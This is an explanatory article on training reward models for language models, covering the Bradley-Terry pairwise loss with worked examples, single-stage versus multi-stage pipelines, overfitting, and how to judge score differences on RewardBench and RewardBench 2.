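# The pairwise ranking loss for reward models, and whether one training stage can replace a multi-stage pipeline

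## What a reward model is and which stages its training can have

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Developers use that number to train a language model to give higher-scoring answers, or to choose the best of several answers it has generated. People, or another language model, judge which of two answers is better or how good a single answer is, and the reward model learns to predict such judgments for answers that nobody has judged. Most reward models learn from comparisons. Developers have added other training stages around this core step, and it is not obvious that each one is worth including.

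A learned reward is needed partly because pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text taken mostly from the internet, rather than to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only had pretraining, supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the full set of later training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

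A model can be trained to imitate good answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an odd choice of synonym, and that it pulls the model toward every human example, including the poor ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had a more basic reason not to rely on imitation. It used simulated robots, and people can recognise a good backflip even if they can't demonstrate it on the robot's body or write a formula for it. A person could score every attempt, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes that too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a modest number of human judgments and fitted a separate model to them,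 which then did the scoring. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

### From word predictor to scorer

A language model's last layer turns its internal state into one value for every token in its vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a score head, a linear layer with a single output. Its input is the last hidden state *h*, the list of numbers that the network computes at the final token, after processing the prompt and the whole answer. The score is *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

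The score head is tiny. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a hidden state of 1,280 numbers, so the head needed about 1,280 weights. These weights start out random, so the first scores are noise. Training then adjusts the head together with the network beneath it. Ziegler and colleagues started from a language model because scoring text requires an understanding of language, which a few thousand labels could hardly provide on their own.

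The starting point for reward models has changed over time. The reward models of Christiano and colleagues scored one- or two-second video clips from Atari games and a robotics simulator. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, without instruction tuning first, and asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations. For style tasks, 5,000 choices were enough, but 60,000 for summarisation produced models that mostly copied whole sentences. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues switched to comparing two summaries at a time, released 64,832 comparisons, and added a stage by starting their reward model from a language model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. This history isn't evidence that the added stage helped, because they also used larger models, collected labels in big batches and worked much more closely with their labelers. *Training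 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests and introduced InstructGPT, whose 1.3-billion-parameter version gave answers that labelers preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Two kinds of label

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is "About ten minutes, then cool it under cold water." Answer B is "Boil it until it is done. Eggs are rich in protein." A labeler can compare the two answers and judge A better. The prompt, the two answers and that judgment form one preference pair. A labeler can instead rate each answer separately, for example giving A 5 out of 5 and B 2 out of 5.

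The comparison doesn't record how much better A is. If B had said "about eleven minutes", a labeler might still have picked A, and the label would be the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this loss of intensity as the weakness of an otherwise simple format. Ratings keep the intensity but are harder to give, because the labeler has to apply one scale consistently across eggs, tax law and love poems. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some domains and equally useful for learning.

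Ratings of 5 for answer A and 2 for answer B imply that A beats B, but the ratings can't be recovered from that preference alone. According to Lambert, the most common practice with scored data is to keep only which answer won. The format also determines the loss, the quantity that training drives down. Preference pairs go with the pairwise loss, also called the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes A's score above B's. Ratings go with rating regression, which pulls A's score toward 5 and B's toward 2.

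Both kinds of label are noisy. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy, drawn from many sources and often based on language models' judgments.

The word "pairwise" often causes confusion because it can describe either a reward model's loss or a kind of judge. A reward model trained with a pairwise loss scores each answer separately, and only the loss compares the two scores. A pairwise judge is a language model that receives the prompt and both answers in one input and names the better answer. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained both kinds of model on the same data and give an example of a judge's output. In the example, a user asks for the names of two ocean species. One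 answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge writes that the user asked for two and picks the first answer.

To rank 16 answers, a reward model computes 16 scores, while a judge that compares every pair needs 120 verdicts. Scores also always give a single order, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that writes text can also score answers one at a time. *CE-RM* (2026) presents one that writes out criteria before scoring an answer, even though its training data came as preference pairs.

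### The stages in order

Put end to end, the stages that developers have used make a pipeline of five.

1. Language model pretraining. The network learns to predict the next token. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained theirs, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens.
2. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The model still produces words at this point, not scores.
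3. Preference pretraining. The score head goes on, and the model trains on a large, cheap and noisy body of preference data. Askell and colleagues took theirs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia.
4. Conversion. This step turns one kind of label or model into another, such as ratings into pairs or a text-generating judge into a scalar scorer. Its place in the order is loose, since labels need converting before whichever stage consumes them.
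5. Fine-tuning on the target preferences, the usually small and expensive set of judgments that the developer actually cares about.

Hardly any pipelines include every stage on the list. Askell and colleagues used pretraining, preference pretraining and fine-tuning. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which concerns reward models for generated music, follows the same outline, with training first on machine-labelled pairs and then on 6,647 human-labelled examples, which include both pairs and ratings from 1 to 5.

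The argument for the middle stages is that reward models overfit quickly, meaning they soon begin to memorise their training pairs. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting even within one pass when they shuffled together comparisons that shared the same answers. A developer with a few thousand human judgments therefore gains little from repeating them and needs other data or a better starting point.

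### What counts as a single stage

Single-stage training turns an existing language model into a reward model in one run with the pairwise loss. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trains the resulting model on human preference pairs for one epoch (one pass through the data). One epoch worked better than the longer schedules tested.

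The "Instruct" in that name means the model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the reward model inherited the first two stages in the list from other people's work. Every reward model discussed here that scores text inherits at least the first. A "single" stage can only sensibly mean one stage that a developer adds to an existing language model. The base model, from which reward model training starts, may or may not have had instruction tuning. Most developers choose between the two by choosing which file to download, but the choice may still affect the result.

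(The same words have another meaning in some of the literature. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, calls a method "two-stage" if it trains a reward model and then trains the language model against it. "One-stage" there means Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods, which train the language model on preferences with no separate reward model at all.)

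The question is whether, with the same base model and the same data, a sequence of stages gives a better reward model than a single run with the pairwise loss. Keeping the data the same matters because preference pretraining typically adds millions of pairs. If the resulting model beats a baseline that saw only ten thousand, the gain may come entirely from the extra pairs, not from the order in which the model saw them. A matched-data control, which is a single-stage baseline with access to all the data the longer pipeline used, would separate the two effects.

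Such a control is easy to build for preference pretraining, where both datasets consist of pairs. It is harder to build for instruction tuning, because a demonstration has no rejected answer and the pairwise loss needs one. Askell and colleagues mention pairing the expert's answer with a sample from a model and counting the expert's as better. But a reward model can rank such pairs correctly by learning to tell human writing from machine writing, a shortcut the same researchers took care to avoid when they built pairs of correct and incorrect code.

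### What the extra stages cost

The three added stages need different data. Instruction tuning needs good answers, written by people or by a model good enough to replace them. Askell and colleagues put a typical preference pretraining dataset at millions of pairs, compared with thousands to tens of thousands for fine-tuning. Votes and edits on public websites supply the pretraining labels for almost nothing, but new human comparisons are expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per human comparison and about a tenth of that for one made by a language model. At those prices, 100,000 human comparisons would cost $200,000 to $500,000, which is a good reason to try the website data first. Having labelers rank several answers at once lowers the cost per pair. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine answers to a prompt, and each ranking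 yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The compute for an extra training stage can look negligible or substantial, depending on what it is compared with. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), a little over 0.1% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. But a developer who downloads a pretrained model doesn't have to do that pretraining, so the relevant comparison is with the final training run. A preference pretraining stage processes roughly a hundred to a thousand times as many pairs as that run.

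Of the extra work a multi-stage pipeline requires, tuning is the easiest to overlook. Askell and colleagues found that their preference pretraining worked better when they rewrote each ranked pair as two good-or-bad comparisons, added a language-modelling loss on the better answer and appended a special token to mark the end of the text. The music pipeline softens its labels in the first round to keep the model from becoming overconfident on noisy judgments. Each of these adjustments took trial and error. If the single-stage baseline did not get a comparable amount, part of any reported gain may come from the tuning rather than the extra stages.

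## How the pairwise loss works, step by step

The pairwise loss is based on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Suppose two answers about boiling an egg, A and B, have strengths of 3.32 and 1.49. A labeler should then prefer A with probability 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 0.69.

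### From strengths to a loss

A strength has to be positive, but a score head can output any number. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* gets round this:

P(A beats B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*(A)) leaves

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The two scores now appear only as their difference, the score gap.

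Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a model, looks for the network weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(gap) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

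which some code writes as log(1 + exp(−gap)), the same quantity. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. A model that gives two labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has the same average probability as one that gives both 0.5, but its average loss is 2.31 against 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive.

The pairwise loss is the same loss used in logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Long before the loss was used for language models, Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft used it in 2005 to train RankNet, a neural network for ranking search results, on pairs of documents for the same query.

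### One pair, worked through

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, and the labeler preferred A. The gap is 0.8, the predicted chance that A wins is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.371.

Training uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each score. The slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), so the gradient is −0.31 for A's score and +0.31 for B's. Training pushes each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so A's goes up and B's goes down by the same amount. If training could move the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, they would become 1.231 and 0.369, and the predicted chance would rise to 0.703.

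Training changes the scores indirectly. The gradient passes into the score head, *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*, and from there into the network beneath. For the weights *w*, the gradient is −0.31 times the difference between the two hidden states (A's minus B's), so *w* shifts toward whatever A's hidden state has more of than B's. For the constant *b*, the −0.31 from one answer and the +0.31 from the other cancel, so the pairwise loss never trains *b*.

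Had the labeler preferred B, the same two scores would give a gap of −0.8. The table adds that case and a few others.

| Score gap | Predicted chance of the label | Loss | Gradient on the preferred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | −0.310 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | −0.690 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | −0.993 |

Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order produce the largest gradients on the scores. The pair at −0.8 produces a gradient about 100 times as large as the pair at 5. A tie produces half the maximum gradient, and a pair that the model has confidently backwards produces nearly the maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to hard-example mining, the practice of training on difficult cases, but it places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores, which is true only among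 pairs already in the right order. Some of the backwards pairs will be labeling errors, and one mislabeled pair at −5 produces as large a gradient as nearly 150 correctly labeled pairs at 5 combined.

Most pairs have a single label. For these, the gradient becomes tiny at large reward gaps but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss a little. If a pair has several labels and 7 out of 10 labelers prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where the predicted chance that A is preferred is exactly 0.7 and the gradient is zero.

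### No zero point

Adding 100 to both egg scores leaves the gap at 0.8, so the loss doesn't change. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt. A reward model could score egg answers around 100 and tax answers around −100 and have the same loss as one that scores both around 0. A tax answer that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an egg answer that scores 1.2, and both could be bad. In practice one network scores every prompt, so these constants depend, more or less by accident, on its starting weights and whatever it has learned elsewhere.

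*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The best one gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Its training used a weighted form of the loss and a final step that extrapolated the model's weights, which may have stretched this range. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one. Such a model can pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but a fixed cut-off score is not a sound way to filter training data across prompts.

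The simplest remedy is to subtract a constant from the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using a running mean of the scores, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero. Subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the differences between prompts.

A centring penalty goes further by adding a small multiple of (*r*(A) + *r*(B))² to the loss. For the egg pair, this pulls the scores from 1.2 and 0.4 toward 0.4 and −0.4, leaving the gap at 0.8. Every pair then tends to have one score above zero and one below, whether both answers are excellent or both are useless. The penalty therefore keeps the scores in a manageable range, but it can't make them measure absolute quality, because the labels contain no information about it.

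Developers can also remove the offset when they use the scores. During reinforcement learning, *Nemotron-Cascade* generates eight answers per prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to all the scores for that prompt. The lack of a fixed scale still made it harder to penalise answers that mix languages, because no fixed number was sure to be a bad score. *Nemotron-Cascade* therefore gives those answers the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

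### What the model assumes about people

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, state the assumptions that earlier work on reward models mostly left implicit. They assume that each answer has a fixed true quality, and that a randomly drawn annotator adds a personal bias to the quality of each answer and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), independently for every comparison, then the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly.

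The exact shape of the bell curve hardly matters, so this assumption is less risky than the others. Using a normal distribution gives the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and after rescaling, the two models' predicted probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point.

A single quality score can't distinguish disagreement among labelers from indifference. If half the labelers want only a cooking time and the other half want an explanation, the best-fitting score gap between a short answer and a long one is zero, the same as if no one had a preference. An answer can also be safe but unhelpful, so one score has to combine both qualities. The labels determine how much each quality counts, so the weighting depends on which labelers and prompts were in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation,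 in which the score represents whatever criteria the annotators used on the answers they saw.

Scores also put answers in a single order, but a group's preferences don't always fit one. Suppose two-thirds of labelers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss can then do no better than give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Sun and colleagues cite Munos and colleagues (2023) for the point that, with such preferences, the highest-scoring answer may not be the one people would choose most often over the alternatives.

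The model has no outcome for a tie either. Wang and colleagues gave labelers no "equally good" option, to discourage noncommittal answers, and had three to five people judge most pairs. They averaged the three most similar judgments, and 22% of the samples came out at zero after rounding. They discarded those, along with the 10% of tasks where even the three closest judgments were far apart. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.878. The filtering seems to have helped, since their best model before extrapolation fell from 93.7 to 92.7 on RewardBench when they put the widely disputed tasks back. But it also removes the pairs that people are split on, which would have taught the reward model to keep some gaps small.

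Preference labels aren't independent when one person, or one kind of person, supplies many of them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a clear case in COMMUNITY, a dataset of conversations whose users labeled their own preferences. Their reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Those users' English was no worse and they discussed the same topics, but nearly all came from a second recruitment wave. Pairs taken from a single ranking, as in InstructGPT's data, aren't independent either.

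### Why so few comparisons are enough

The Bradley-Terry model developed in settings where each contestant competes many times. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous language models. It had 130 models and over 1.7 million votes, so each model had competed more than 26,000 times on average. In reward modelling the contestants are the answers, and a typical answer is compared once, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 10,000 answers that is roughly 90,000 (ignoring constant factors), but a developer would have only 5,000. Those 5,000 pairs also have no answers in common, so nothing links the scores in one pair to those in another.

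This problem can be solved because a reward model computes all the scores with one function, whose input is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. A sports analyst can similarly estimate a new team's chances from its players and budget before it has played a match. Statisticians worked out the linear version of this approach in 1973. Training then estimates the function instead of a separate score for each answer, so every comparison helps, even one between answers that never appear again.

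Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way approaches the true preference probabilities as data grows, if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and training gets close to the best fit. They describe this as the first such result for reward models, but it is a guarantee about the limit, and little follows from it for ordinary datasets. The error bound shrinks as a power of the number of comparisons, and the exponent gets smaller as the embedding gets longer. With an embedding of 2,000 numbers and a reward about as smooth as a twice-differentiable function, the exponent is around 0.002, so doubling the data barely lowers the bound. If a few thousand pairs work in practice, the more likely reason is that pretraining has already arranged the embeddings so that quality is easy to predict from them.

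Their second argument is that the Bradley-Terry form isn't needed. To choose the best of several answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, a property they call order consistency. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter for this purpose, though it does affect reinforcement learning that trades the score off against another penalty. An ordinary classifier could therefore be used instead. It takes one answer at a time and learns to predict whether that answer won its comparison, and its output before the sigmoid serves as the score.

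They tested this in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and an existing reward model in place of human labelers. Each trained scorer picked the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model then judged that pick. The classifiers generally did better than the pairwise loss, and their performance dropped less as labels got noisier. The pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but human labels probably have a higher error rate. If two labelers err independently, the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time.

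It is surprising that the Bradley-Terry model lost, because the simulated labelers made errors according to a sigmoid of the true gap, which is the kind of noise the model assumes. However, the experiments trained only small models on top of frozen embeddings. A developer who fine-tunes all 70 billion parameters with the pairwise loss also changes the embeddings, so the comparison could come out differently.

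Neither method requires both answers to come from the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues got better reward models from comparisons across prompts. The benefit was largest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality. When they built pairs from the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful scorer, and using cross-prompt pairs fixed this. The advantage shrank when they used the best and worst of the ten. These results are in some tension with their own theory, which favours comparing answers of nearly equal quality because the estimated gap becomes unstable when one answer is almost certain to win. Apparently the noise in comparisons between similar answers was the bigger problem. Their stand-in labeler could score any text, whereas a person would have to decide whether an answer about eggs is better than an answer about taxes.

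### Why a second pass does harm

Wang and colleagues trained their pairwise models on 6,766 pairs in batches of 128, or about 53 updates per epoch. Training for more than one epoch drastically raised the loss on held-out pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench. One epoch was also best in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which used 82,000 pairs and about 320 updates per epoch, though its developers don't name overfitting as the cause. *Command A* (2025), on a language model from the company Cohere, reports a "catastrophic collapse" on a second epoch over the same data. Its developers avoided this by training in two stages on different data.

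Fifty-three updates may be enough to memorise the preference labels, because they contain very little information. Each label is one bit, so 6,766 of them fit in about 850 bytes, and the model has 70 billion parameters. In principle, even the score head could memorise them alone. Llama-3.1-70B has a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, and a linear function with more weights than pairs can put every pair in its labeled order, unless some of the differences between hidden states are linear combinations of others. Training a model to imitate answers gives it far more to fit, since a 300-token answer sets 300 prediction targets.

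Once every training pair is in the right order, doubling all the scores lowers the training loss without changing any ranking. If the model scores the preferred answer in a held-out pair 0.8 below the other, the same doubling raises the loss on that pair from 1.17 to 1.78. Rating regression has a finite target for each answer, which may be part of why Wang and colleagues could run it for two epochs on ratings of much the same material.

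Verhoeven and colleagues measured what a reward model memorises. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, so that each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of 5. A pair counts as memorised to the extent that training on it makes the model more confident in the correct ranking. For the vast majority of pairs, models that had trained on the pair ranked it correctly more often than models that had not, but the difference was rarely large.

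Memorisation was strongest on pairs where the user had a clear preference, even though hard pairs have larger gradients. The model learned to score the two answers far apart when it had trained on the pair, but it didn't recognise equally clear preferences in pairs it hadn't seen. In PRISM, one of the two datasets, this is partly because the researchers included users' stated margins in the loss, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where they didn't. The reward model also picked up on which of 21 language models had written an answer. This helps because people do prefer some models' answers, but it fails when a usually weaker model gives the better answer. The reward models did especially badly on such pairs when they hadn't trained on them. Tests with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

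Softer labels keep the loss from rewarding an ever-wider gap. If the label is 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises if the gap widens further. *Command A* uses 0.999 for its most trusted pairs, which puts the minimum at 6.9, and 0.5 for trusted ties, which puts it at zero. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) softens the labels during training by repeatedly updating them with the model's own predicted probabilities. Answers that appear in few comparisons then barely move from their initial scores, while answers with plenty of comparisons still reach the scores that the data support. In a typical preference dataset, nearly every answer appears only once, so this method strongly limits how far most scores move.

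## How reward models are compared and how large a difference counts

Most claims that a loss or an extra training stage improves a reward model rest on ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. Developers used to measure this on pairs held out from existing preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues point out in *RewardBench* (2024) that people disagree about such pairs so often that accuracy can't rise much above 60 to 70%. They built a public test from pairs where one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer.

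### Two public tests

RewardBench sorts its 2,985 pairs into four categories. Chat mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Chat-Hard contains trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt. Safety tests whether a reward model ranks refusals higher when requests are dangerous and real answers higher when requests are harmless but contain alarming words. Reasoning pairs correct maths and code with faulty versions. Each category score is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, except that in Reasoning the 447 maths pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. The overall score is the mean of the four category scores, so one Chat pair affects it more than five times as much as one code pair.

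The 2024 version of the score also included a fifth category, made of older test sets, at half weight. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leader at the time, scored 89.0 with that category and averages 90.8 without it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of open reward models, lists it at 90.4. Small differences between scores from different papers therefore mean very little.

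Many reward models now score near the top of the scale. Earlier open models reach 95.1 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, who report that their own best 8-billion-parameter model scores higher.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. Nearly all come with four answers, only one of which is correct, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Five of its six domains are factuality, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety and focus, which means staying on the topic of the prompt. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the gaps among the right ones small. The overall score is again the plain mean of the domain scores.

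Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The best model in the table by Malik and colleagues, from the family that Liu and colleagues trained, scores 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. In 2026, *CE-RM* measured scores of 90.6 on RewardBench and 79.8 on RewardBench 2 for Qwen3-Max, a general language model that writes criteria and then scores each answer.

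Some papers leave out part of the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties because it doesn't suit a judge that picks one best answer. Without Ties, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Malik and colleagues trained would average 73.6 instead of 76.1.

### The error of a RewardBench score

The pairs in a test are a sample of all the pairs its makers could have included, so another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model ranks a share *p* of *n* pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table shows this standard error for the best model that Wang and colleagues trained before extrapolating its weights. The figure for Reasoning is calculated assuming equal accuracy on maths and code.

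| Category | Pairs | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 98.0 | 0.74 |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | 85.7 | 1.64 |
| Safety | 740 | 94.3 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 96.7 | 0.51 |
| Overall | 2,985 | 93.7 | 0.51 |

The standard error of the overall score is a quarter of the square root of the summed squares of the four category standard errors. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so this model's score is 93.7 ± 1.0. Chat-Hard contributes nearly two-thirds of the variance because it is small and models still get many of its pairs wrong. Nine more correct Chat-Hard pairs would raise the overall score by half a point.

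(The code pairs aren't really independent, since they come from the same 164 problems in six programming languages. Even if a model made identical mistakes in all six, the overall error would only rise to 0.54.)

If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 0.73 points. A gap therefore has to exceed about 1.4 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Many published gains are too small to interpret by that standard. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 for its method and 93.1 for an established model of the same size.

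Two reward models are scored on the same pairs and tend to fail on the same ones. Pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, so a paired test counts only the pairs on which they differ. Suppose model X gets nine more Chat-Hard pairs right than model Y, an accuracy gap of two points. If those nine are the only pairs on which they differ, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result about 0.4% of the time. If they differ on 81 pairs, with X right on 45 and Y on 36, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

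For RewardBench as a whole, the same reasoning lowers the 1.4-point threshold to about 1.1 if the two models share half their mistakes, and to about 0.8 if they share three-quarters. The overlap is probably large for models trained from one base model on similar data, as in most comparisons between training stages. It can't be calculated from papers that print only category averages, although Lambert and colleagues released the individual scores for the models they tested. Without individual results, it is reasonable to treat a gap above 1.4 points as more than sampling error and a gap below 0.8 as weak evidence by itself. Whether a gap between those values is more than sampling error depends on the overlap, which nobody has reported.

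RewardBench 2 is noisier because its domains are smaller (160 prompts for precise instructions, 102 for Ties) and its scores are further from 100%, where errors are larger. If we treat Ties as ordinary accuracy, the standard error of the top model's 84.1 is about 1.1 points, and an unpaired difference has to reach about 3 points to count. But the scores are also much more spread out, with more than 11 points between first and twenty-first place in the published table, so the test can still separate good models from mediocre ones.

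### Other sources of false gains

The estimate of sampling error is based on one model, trained and tested once. Wang and colleagues instead saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every ten updates, tested the last one and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported whichever scored highest on RewardBench. They also tried three learning rates for each method, giving up to twelve candidates per method. If twelve models were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 0.8 points above their average by chance. Checkpoints from one run share most of their mistakes, so the increase from chance is probably closer to half that.

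The bonus largely cancels when every method gets the same number of tries, but some methods got more than others. To combine five predicted attributes into one score, Wang and colleagues tried 21 weights for each attribute, about four million combinations, and compared them on RewardBench itself. The result still scored below a model that predicted helpfulness alone. They also tried nearly 30 strengths for the weight extrapolation that raised their best model from 93.7 to 94.1. That 0.4-point gain is within sampling error even before allowing for the search.

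Reward model scores also depend on the random seed, which sets the score head's starting weights and usually the order of the training pairs. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds therefore produce different models. The error calculated above leaves out this variation because it treats the trained model as fixed. A developer who runs each recipe once can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better recipe or a lucky seed. *Beyond Rubrics* averages three evaluations of one model, but this reduces only the randomness of a judge that generates text.

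Running several seeds helps only if the developer reports the average or spread of the results. Malik and colleagues list only the best model across seeds and settings for each combination of base model and data. Eight of the eighteen listed models were trained for two epochs, which is evidence against a strict one-epoch rule. It is weaker evidence that a second epoch helps, because the list omits the other runs.

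Overlap between training and test prompts can also inflate a score. After Wang and colleagues submitted their paper, a maintainer of RewardBench told them that 42 of their training prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a test prompt. When they retrained the model without those prompts, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. They consider the effect minimal, because many of the matches were stock openings such as "I want you to act as a novelist" and the answers came from different models. That is plausible, but the drop of 0.4 is about as large as some of the gains in the same paper, and a difference that small could come from either contamination or noise. Malik and colleagues reduced this risk by taking about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations and checking all their prompts against twenty common evaluations.

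The test labels can also favour models trained on certain data. In Chat-Hard, GPT-4 supplied the labels for 176 of the 456 pairs. Wang and colleagues compared their best model, which scored 85.7 in this category, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 91.4. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets with human labels, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the GPT-4 subsets. The Skywork model's training data included pairs judged by GPT-4. Weighted by size, the GPT-4 subsets account for about 5 points of the 5.7-point gap, or roughly 1.3 points of the overall score, which is more than most of the gains discussed here.

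Wang and colleagues had an interest in this explanation because their own model trailed the Skywork model. Their explanation is still more likely than the alternative, which is that the Skywork model is better at resisting answers written to fool a judge. The GPT-4 subsets mostly contain such answers, but two of the human-labelled subsets also contain them, and the Skywork model had almost no lead there.

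### Ranking accuracy and the trained language model

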